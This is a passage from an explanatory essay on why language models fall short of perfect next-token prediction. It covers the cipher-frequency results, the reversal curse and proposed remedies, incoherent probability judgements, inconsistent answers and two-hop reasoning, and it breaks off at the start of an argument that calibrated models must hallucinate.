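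McCoy and colleagues compare performance across tasks and don't claim that models are incapable of the harder ones. They estimated frequencies from public web collections rather than from GPT-4's training data. Frequency also doesn't explain all the results, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3.

### What a rare rule is worth

Rare tasks barely affect the average loss, and some ciphers are much rarer than others. Suppose one token in 100 million belongs to a plain English sentence that comes right after the same sentence in the shift-13 cipher. A model that can't decode the cipher has to predict the plain sentence as ordinary English, with a loss of perhaps 3.7 bits per token, while a model that can decode it has almost no loss. Learning the cipher would therefore lower the average loss by 0.000000037 bits. McCoy and colleagues estimate that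 a shift of 2 is about 60 times rarer, so learning it would lower the average loss by about one-sixtieth as much. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 150,000 such tokens for shift-13 and 2,500 for shift-2.

A general rule would cover all 25 shifts, but it would only slightly improve the predictions of a model that had already learned the common shifts separately. GPT-4's scores look like those of such a model.

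Loss also helps explain why a model might settle for knowing even a popular cipher imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues describe decoding with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{plain}\mid\text{cipher})\;\propto\;P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{plain})\times P(\text{plain})$$

One of their test sentences was about the need to "collaborate with otters", and GPT-4 decoded "otters" as "others". In the shift-13 cipher, "otters" is "bggref" and "others" is "bguref", which differ by one letter. Suppose a model has learned the letters well but not perfectly, and sees "bggref" in that sentence.

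| Candidate | Fit to the cipher | Probability in the sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| otters | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| others | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The wrong word, "others", comes out about 111 times as likely as the correct one, "otters". With exact knowledge of the cipher, the fit of "others" would be zero and "otters" would be certain.

However, this mistake adds very little to the training loss. The model's loss on "otters" would be 6.8 bits, but by the probabilities in the table the word appears only once for every 10,000 appearances of "others", so the average is less than a thousandth of a bit per appearance of "others". Real messages are mostly plausible English, so an approximate cipher combined with a good sense of English predicts nearly all of them. The exact rule improves predictions mainly on improbable text, which is rare.

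This is a gap between the model's predictions and perfect prediction that the average loss does not show. When a user brings a task that web pages rarely contain, the problem becomes that the training data has too few examples of it.

### Writing out the steps

All these results come from models that had to answer more or less at once. If a model writes out its working, each result becomes part of the prompt, and the model can use it in the next step. Decoding "Ygnn" then breaks into small questions, such as which letter comes two places before *g*, and each of these is far more common in text than the whole task.

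Reliability on each step then matters a great deal. A model that gets 98 per cent of letters right would decode a 40-letter sentence correctly only 45 per cent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right would do so 96 per cent of the time. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that prompting for step-by-step answers can raise accuracy substantially, but used plain prompts because they were comparing tasks with one another.

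Their scores are now out of date. Leading models of 2025 and 2026 commonly write long reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more reliable. In pretraining, the weight given to a cipher shift of 2 depends on how often people use it, but in reinforcement learning, developers choose how often each kind of problem appears. They can also reward a correct answer to a rare problem as much as a correct answer to a common one.

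Lower pretraining loss contributes too. Llama 3.1 8B is not much larger than GPT-J, and it can't have reached 98 per cent on two-digit sums through written working, because each model gave its answer as a single token. Outsiders can't easily separate the two contributions in the leading commercial models, because that would require running the base model on the same problems with and without written steps, and developers seldom release those base models.

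In 2024 the McCoy group repeated its tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as joining the second letters of words. But it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

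## The reversal curse

GPT-4 may have failed on rare ciphers because its training text contained too few examples of them. Language models can also fail on facts they have learned well, if a question reverses the order used in the training text. In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

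### Invented celebrities

Web text states many well-known facts in both orders, so real facts make a poor test. Berglund and colleagues instead had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 base models, continuing their training on a small set of sentences about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Sentences about a third group of 30 used both orders, to show the models that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in at least 30 wordings, and the test questions used new ones.

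| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These scores are from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50 per cent score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model that fails to produce the right name might still have learned a weak link to it. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same dataset. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had a probability of about 1 in 35,000 and a random name about 1 in 29,000. The random name was slightly more likely on average in 11 of the 12 runs, which covered models of four sizes, but none of the 12 differences was statistically significant.

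Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help models overcome the reversal curse. The same failure appeared in a different kind of task, in which Llama models learned instructions for answering particular questions. The models were right more than 80 per cent of the time after training on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", but less than 7 per cent when the instructions put the answer before the question.

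In the test on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79 per cent of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child that it had got right in this direction. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent in these pairs, it gave the right name for 33 per cent of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each question.

This test is less controlled than the first. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information, and the prompt included an example whose right answer was "I don't know". But base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

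Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is also unlike pretraining, but two other groups reached similar conclusions in 2023 without relying on it. According to Berglund and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and found that the models failed completely to generalize in reverse. Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining examples had most influenced particular outputs, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in which A came before B raised the chance of a model producing B after A far more than examples in which B came first. The same was true of English-to-Mandarin translation.

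### What left-to-right training leaves out

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the failure with a text of only two tokens. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to calculate the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,x_2) \;=\; p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1) \;=\; p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

For the true distribution, both calculations give the same result. A language model reads from left to right, so its training loss is

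$$-\log q(x_1) \;-\; \log q(x_2\mid x_1)$$

The model's probability for the first token given the second, *q*(*x*₁ | *x*₂), does not appear in the loss, so training never adjusts it directly.

Suppose a source picks one of 1,000 married couples at random and writes the wife's name and then the husband's, as in "Alice Bob". Each name belongs to one person and is a single token. A perfect predictor gives each wife's name a probability of 1/1,000 and then her husband's name a probability of 1. Its loss is about 10 bits on the wife's name, which is the source's entropy, and zero on the husband's. Someone could find Bob's wife by entering each wife's name in turn until the model predicts "Bob". But if they enter "Bob" alone, the model can output anything, because no text from this source begins with a husband's name.

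Kitouni and colleagues tested the idea with artificial pairs of keys and values, each made of several tokens. They trained models on every pair in one order, and on questions and answers in both directions for some of the pairs. On the remaining questions, a left-to-right model was right 100 per cent of the time when asked for the value and 0 per cent when asked for the key.

Models trained on each text both forwards and backwards also scored 0 per cent. Reversing the tokens turns "Tom Cruise" into "Cruise Tom", but a reverse question requires his name in its usual order after his mother's. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact did work, but somebody has to mark where each name begins and ends.

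As a remedy, Kitouni and colleagues favour hiding a random fraction of the tokens, from none to all, and training the model to fill them in from the rest. Over many examples the model learns to predict every part of a text from every other part. The model scored 100 per cent in both directions. Hiding a fixed fraction gave only 21 and 22 per cent, partly because a name can be longer than the stretch that the training hides.

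They also repeated part of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, using biographies of 10,000 fictional people. The left-to-right model always gave the right birth date for a name, but never the right name for a birth date. Training on random fractions raised accuracy at giving the name to 68 per cent, though only after many more passes through the data than the forward direction needed.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

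As a control, Berglund and colleagues gave the models the fact in the prompt, in a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and asked who the director was. GPT-3 models of every size scored 100 per cent, except that the smallest scored 96.67 per cent in one direction. So the models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but not one learned in training.

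The difference between learning from the prompt and learning from fine-tuning seems to extend beyond reversal. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lampinen and colleagues that compared the two. Language models can reason flexibly from information in the prompt, but they often use what they have learned in their weights less flexibly.

The models may not understand inverse relations well enough to apply them to stored facts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text stated every relation both ways, as in "Arthur is the father of Ben" and "Ben is the son of Arthur". For 500 test families, it gave only one of the two statements. The researchers then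 used two kinds of question to test the meaning of a relation separately from the order of the names.

| Question after training on "Arthur is the father of Ben" | Needs the inverse relation? | Order of the names | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Arthur? | Yes | Same as in training | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of Ben? | No | Reversed | About 50% |

Answering the second question takes only a fact the text stated outright, but the networks did much worse on it. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although their meaning does not change with direction. When Zhu and colleagues stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that word order causes the failure and that the networks had learned what the relations mean.

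They also found that networks can get better at applying a relation while getting worse at storing facts. With more training families, the networks became able to infer the inverse of a statement in the prompt about people they had never seen, and accuracy on this task rose suddenly from near zero to above 95 per cent. But accuracy on the test families' unstated facts, even in the favourable order, fell below 5 per cent at 200,000 training families. Deeper networks recovered much of that accuracy, so the smaller ones had probably lacked the capacity to store all the names. These were single training runs on text made from templates, and the sudden rise may come partly from shortcuts, because each prompt contained only a few names.

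### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how Transformers represent the people and things that names refer to. In one experiment, they replaced each entity's name with a single learned token. They trained a standard Transformer on many facts in both directions and others in only one, then tested it on the missing directions. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When they gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0 per cent.

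Wang and Sun suggest that the reversal curse arises partly because a model can represent the same person in two ways. If a model learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, its upper layers produce a representation of Mary that leads to her name as the answer, but when Mary is the subject, its lower layers build a representation of her from the tokens of her name. Next-token training doesn't require the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Mary as an answer may be unavailable when she is the subject.

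The second reason is interference between similar names. If Mary Stone and Mary Jones activate some of the same neurons, a training step that changes the representation of one also changes that of the other, in proportion to the overlap.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict its own internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's tokens. This made substantial reversal possible, but performance fell in deeper networks and when more entities shared a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer, which stores each name almost separately, improved performance considerably, though the layer alone didn't help a standard Transformer. Wang and Sun stress that their design requires knowing in advance where each name is and that no two names refer to the same thing, which ordinary text doesn't guarantee.

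### Sentences that state the obvious

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a one-layer Transformer trained on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob" can answer reverse questions, such as who Bob's wife is. It can do this if its training data also includes sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which would teach a person nothing.

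Their proof is about the table of links between names that the network learns. Gradient descent on this simple network tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is usually lower for tables with simple, repeated patterns. For a single couple, let a link of strength 1 lead from Alice to Bob, and let *x* be the strength of the link from Bob to Alice.

| Training data | Alice to Alice | Alice to Bob | Bob to Alice | Bob to Bob | Nuclear norm |
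|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's husband is Bob" only | 0 | 1 | *x* | 0 | 1 + *x* |
| With the identity sentences | 2 | 1 | *x* | 2 | √(17 − 2*x* + *x*²) |

The first norm is smallest when *x* is 0, so the network learns no link from Bob to Alice. The second falls from 4.12 at *x* = 0 to 4 at *x* = 1, so the network learns a reverse link that no sentence stated. The relation in the question then determines which name scores higher. If "wife" subtracts 2 from every husband's score, Bob scores 0 and Alice scores 1 on the question "Who is Bob's wife?"

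Ma and colleagues tested a real language model by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly paired couples. Simple identity sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" left its accuracy on reverse questions at zero. With sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six copies of each forward fact, accuracy reached about 50 per cent. The same method worked about as well for parents and children.

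This wording comes closer to stating the reverse fact than Ma and colleagues' description suggests. It answers the question "Whose wife is she?" for a person the text calls "Alice's husband", and another sentence in the data names that person as Bob, so the model only has to connect the two. The model also often learned the wrong shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it gave Bob as the name of Bob's wife.

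Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100 per cent when the names were numbers, each a single token, and about 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. This fits Wang and Sun's result, since the network has little to assemble when a name is a single token.

### Why masked diffusion models do better

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. Its training resembles Kitouni and colleagues' remedy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, such a model was about 4 percentage points more accurate on reverse questions than on forward ones. The usual explanation is that the model learns to use text on both sides of a gap.

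Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this explanation is incomplete. If the training sentence is "A is B", hiding A teaches the model to recover A from a B that comes later. A reverse question gives B first and hides what follows, so the model must recover A from a B that comes earlier, which this training doesn't guarantee it can do.

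Their account splits the evidence for an answer into two factors. In a one-layer model, the contribution of token B to the score of A is

$$\alpha \times Y_{A,B}$$

Here *Y*<sub>A,B</sub> measures how strongly B supports A wherever B appears, and α is the hidden position's attention to B. Learning to recover A from a later B increases *Y*<sub>A,B</sub>, and the model can use the same value to answer the reverse question if the hidden position attends strongly enough to B. Training a left-to-right model on "A is B" increases how strongly A supports B, which is a different entry in the table.

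In one-layer experiments, the masked diffusion model answered 34 to 56 per cent of reverse queries correctly, depending on text length, while a left-to-right model scored 0 per cent. The way a model represents position also affected the results, as the theory predicts.

| How the model represents position | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A learned code added to each token | 11.5% | 27.8% |
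| Rotation by relative distance (RoPE) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Attention penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The first method mixes position into the stored evidence, so the model can't fully reuse it elsewhere. The other two affect only attention. Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on statements about parents and children in one order. The probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily but stayed below that for forward questions. Their proofs apply only to one-layer models. The larger experiments are consistent with the same mechanism but don't establish it.

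### Two entries for one fact

Even a model that answers in both directions may not store the fact as one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide tokens. One used a model that reads in both directions. The other used a left-to-right model and placed a copy of each sentence, with some tokens hidden, before the complete sentence. Most training facts appeared in both orders. The rest appeared in only one, and the tests asked for the reverse.

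Next-token training scored close to zero on all four of their datasets. In the simplest, the training set contained 39,800 statements about 1,000 entities. For all but 200 of these statements, the set also included the same fact stated in reverse, so a shortage of examples of the pattern can't explain the failure. The table gives the other two methods' scores on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Reads in both directions | Left to right, with gaps | Either, if training never hides A |
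|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still hid other parts of each sentence, but never the entity the reverse question asked for. Both methods then failed completely. A model seems to learn to produce A from B only if training sometimes requires it to predict A. The sentence that worked for Ma and colleagues met this condition, since its answer was Alice.

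Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the repaired models' activations for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, which suggests that the models store them separately. They also looked for a consistent change in the activations that turns any fact into its reverse, but a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the activation difference between a fact and its reverse from that between two other facts. Which facts it confused depended on the training method. A linear probe could miss a more complicated connection, but the repaired models appear to have learned the reverse as a second fact instead of working it out from the first, as a person would.

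### Newer models

GPT-4's scores are from 2023, and later models have replaced it. Most of the newer studies use small models, because researchers can control the order in which facts appear in their training data. These studies therefore show why the failure happens more clearly than how often it happens in the leading commercial systems. Wang and Sun tested o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but they put the facts in the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse them.

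The Tom Cruise example is no longer a useful test, because papers about the curse state the fact in both orders. Current systems can also get around the problem by searching the web, which puts the fact into the prompt. A model that reasons at length could instead list likely actors and recall each one's mother, as with the 1,000 wives, using only the direction it learned. Such a list is manageable for famous actors, but not for a person who could be anybody's parent. A fair test would therefore use obscure facts and turn off both search and written reasoning.

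### Closeness or coverage

The chain rule does not show that a perfect predictor must answer reverse questions. Its second form gives the probability that Alice came before Bob in a text, whereas a reverse question puts Bob first and asks what comes next. The two probabilities are the same only if the source also writes about the couple in the other order. The coverage step fails for a source that always puts wives first, so a model can have zero excess loss on that source and still fail when the prompt starts with a husband.

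People write about most facts in both orders, at least occasionally. A genealogy might say that Mary Lee Pfeiffer had a son called Tom Cruise, and a quiz might ask for the composer of a piece of music. A perfect predictor of all text would give the right name a high probability in those places, so it would have no reversal curse. A real model that gives the right name no more probability than a random name has excess loss there. So ordinary language models show the reversal curse mainly because their predictions are not close enough to perfect.

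The reversal curse also has very little effect on average loss. If a reversed fact of this kind comes up once in every 10 million tokens, and the model loses 15 bits on the name, as GPT-3 did on the invented celebrities, the average loss rises by 0.0000015 bits per token. That is about 1/150,000 of the re-fitted estimate of Chinchilla's total distance from the floor.

The corpus contains the name of Tom Cruise's mother, so this loss doesn't come from missing information, unlike the loss on Kalai and colleagues' birthdays. Berglund and colleagues add that in real text "B is A" becomes more likely once "A is B" has appeared, because writers vary the order of their sentences. A model that had learned this pattern and applied it to its own training data would have predicted reversed sentences better, even for newly learned facts.

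One objection is that "B is A" is often not how a text continues. Most documents that mention the first woman in space go on to something other than "is Valentina Tereshkova", and a good predictor should do the same. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model predicts what people would write, so it might have inferred a fact without producing it.

Their comparison with random names answers most of this objection. Suppose only one text in 1,000 that began with a description went on to give the person's name. The correct name would then have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, which is about 35 times what GPT-3 gave it and far higher than the probability of a random name. Four of the ten test prompts also led straight to a name, including one that asked who the person was, so little else was likely to come next.

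The objection is stronger against GPT-4's score on celebrities' parents. More than one person may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and a question that names a celebrity and asks for a parent has a much clearer answer than one that names an obscure person and asks for a child. Some of the gap between the two directions could therefore be real uncertainty that a perfect predictor would share.

Some statements should not be reversed. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice, and a model that learned to swap names everywhere would be a worse predictor. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities in which each relation held in only one direction. A model trained on sentences with the entities swapped, and no marker of the swap, drew the wrong inference 44 per cent of the time. Adding a marker reduced the error rate to zero, as did training with random fractions of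 the tokens hidden.

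## Contradictory answers and incoherent probabilities

A model with the reversal curse can name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. This gap in its knowledge doesn't make its answers contradictory. Language models also give pairs of answers that can't both be right. They reject sums they have just worked out and assign an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 1. Only some of these contradictions are evidence that a model is far from perfect prediction.

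### Which contradictions count

Suppose one web page gives a homeopath's advice on hay fever and another gives a medical textbook's. A perfect predictor would continue the first by recommending a homeopathic remedy and the second by saying that the remedy works no better than a placebo. The continuations contradict each other because the writers disagree, and a model that made them agree would have a higher loss.

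*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". People's written answers to both questions are almost always right, so their entropy is close to zero. A model that gives "False" a high probability therefore has a large excess loss. ChatGPT, like most of the models in these tests, had also gone through post-training, so its mistakes are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

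Probabilities that a model writes out as answers are harder to interpret than its next-token probabilities. After "The winner of the election is", the next-token probabilities for the two parties' names can't add up to more than 1. But if a user asks separately how likely each party is to win, the model answers in text, such as "60%", and nothing in the network's design makes the two answers consistent. If the same mixture of coherent people answered every question, a perfect predictor's average answers would be coherent too, since averages of numbers that add up to 1 also add up to 1. But people often judge probabilities incoherently, and the wording of a question can change who is likely to be answering it.

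### Probabilities that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B) \qquad\qquad P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

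When people answer such questions, the second sum averages about zero, but the first averages above zero because it has more positive terms than negative ones. The models' answers showed the same pattern. One explanation is that each answer moves towards 50 per cent, as it would if someone imagined a few cases and combined them with a prior belief. Each answer in the table has moved one-fifth of the way to 50 per cent.

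| Weather | Coherent probability | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The first sum is now 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10, while the second is still zero. Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation, but their data couldn't rule out a rival theory in which random noise distorts the imagined cases. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, though no model's probabilities were coherent. People make the same errors, so a good predictor of human judgements would make them too. The models' errors are therefore weak evidence that they aren't close to perfect prediction.

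Incoherent forecasts can also guarantee that anyone who bets on them loses money. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that no other party can win. Someone could sell the forecaster two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps $0.20.

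Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a measure by treating the forecasts as prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. Moving both parties' prices from 0.6 to 0.5 earns −0.18 on the winner and +0.22 on the loser, for a certain profit of 0.04. For forecasts *a* and *b* of an event and its opposite, the largest profit a trader can guarantee is

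$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Bigr)$$

The profit is zero when the forecasts *a* and *b* add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both sums are off by 0.1. An error of the same size gives a larger profit when the forecasts are near 0 or 1.

A profit of 0.01 or more counted as a failure. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the checks on opposites and 56 per cent of those on rewordings. Inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but the link varied by check. For conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, while for opposites it was 0.60 and −0.36.

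Paleka and colleagues also adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes the checks on opposites and rewordings.

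Some newer models are much more coherent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models records from which they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source was careful. Suppose the source has a 0.7 probability of being careful, and its reports are true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. A report is then true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

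The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies, typically equivalent to 7 to 9 points for a probability near 50 per cent, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The discrepancies were close to zero when the prompt stated every number and the task was a plain calculation, and largest for verbal claims with several linked parts.

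In every model, larger discrepancies were associated with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because two correct answers can't disagree. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two best models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. The comparison covers only 95 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings. It also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

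### Coin tosses in a prompt

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models' token predictions instead of the probabilities the models write out. They used the martingale property, which requires that, given the same data, a predictor's probability for the next result equal its average probability for any later result.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After three heads in four tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. A predictor can then simulate that toss. If it comes up heads, the probability of heads on the toss after it rises to 5/7, and if it comes up tails, the probability falls to 4/7. The weighted average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Simulated tosses contain no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change the prediction on average.

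A predictor that moved to 0.8 after an imagined head and 0.6 after an imagined tail would average 0.73, raising its estimate without seeing another toss. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. The property applies only when the order of the results doesn't matter. In the example of the two coins that somebody secretly swaps, the correct probability of heads after one head is 0.60 for the next toss and 0.58 for the one after.

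Researchers gave models 50 simulated coin results and sampled many continuations from each model. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they left this range more often. GPT-3, a base model, did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, perhaps because the later two were instruction-tuned. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version in which sentences described patients' symptoms and diseases.

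The long continuations are weak evidence against the models being close to perfect predictors. A list of coin results on a web page may stop, change subject or have been made up by a person, so a perfect predictor of web text would sometimes stop treating it as a coin. Errors also accumulate, as Falck and colleagues point out. A model with a 1 per cent chance of departing from the pattern at each toss has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance within 100. GPT-3's success on the short continuations suggests that a base model can come close to the ideal on such simple data.

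### Answers that a model rejects

ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but said "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. To see how common such contradictions were, Li and colleagues had models produce answers and then judge them in a new prompt. For sums, a model wrote one correct answer and one deliberately wrong one, then had to say whether an answer picked from the two was right. A model that always said yes would therefore be consistent only about half the time.

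| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| Changing one number to reach a new total | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Writing in line with an assigned persona | 79.6% | 52.0% |

The two arithmetic rows are the best evidence against closeness because each question has one right answer, whereas readers could reasonably disagree about which persona a passage fits. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, only on the cases where its two answers agreed. Its consistency rose from 60 to 93 per cent, and its answers also became more accurate, even without labels showing which were correct.

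In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found models that could explain a concept but not apply it. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a non-rhyming word, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. The researchers think no person would give this combination of answers, so they compare the model's apparent understanding to a Potemkin village, a facade with nothing behind it.

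Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, their average failure score was 0.55 for recognizing examples of the concept, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing text to fit it. Guessing would score 1 on the recognition task, so 0.55 means the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but reported no human scores on the same tasks. Some labels also depended on expert judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias.

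In a separate test, models judged whether examples they had just written fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means chance level, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But on another test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46.

Training text could produce this pattern even if none of its writers contradicted themselves. Thousands of pages define an ABAB poem in nearly the same words, so a model can predict the definition mostly by recall. Completing a new poem requires finding a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning, and general text seldom follows a definition with a new example. A perfect predictor would do both well, since people who can explain the rhyme scheme can usually follow it.

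### Two facts that don't combine

A model can also know two facts and fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the two facts from separate documents and could recall each one. They could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they first wrote out who the spouse was, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

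The training data included two-step questions about 450 other sets of people, with answers, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. The layers in which the facts are stored don't explain it either. Information passes through a Transformer's layers in one direction, so the network must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the first kind of fact into the early layers of a Llama model and the second kind into later ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that a network's representation of Hay as an answer differs from its representation of Hay as the subject of a question, which is close to Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse.

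Models could, however, combine the facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes do so if one fact came from pretraining. For example, after training on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Models answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly and could recall the pretrained fact about 65 per cent of the time, so they combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where they could recall the pretrained one.

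A perfect predictor of a source that mentioned Russ's wife growing up in Showing would have to make this connection, so the models fail because they are not close enough to perfect prediction. The failure adds little to their average loss, because a writer who mentions the city usually gives the wife's name as well. The results also make success on real facts hard to interpret, since a model that immediately names the wife of the singer of "Imagine" may have been trained on text that states the answer directly.

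### Facts seen only once

Good prediction itself leads to some false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes them. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in natural text, on average, with about the same probability. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt.

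One of their examples is "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether such a sentence is true. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a corpus has a million posts about lunches, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions.
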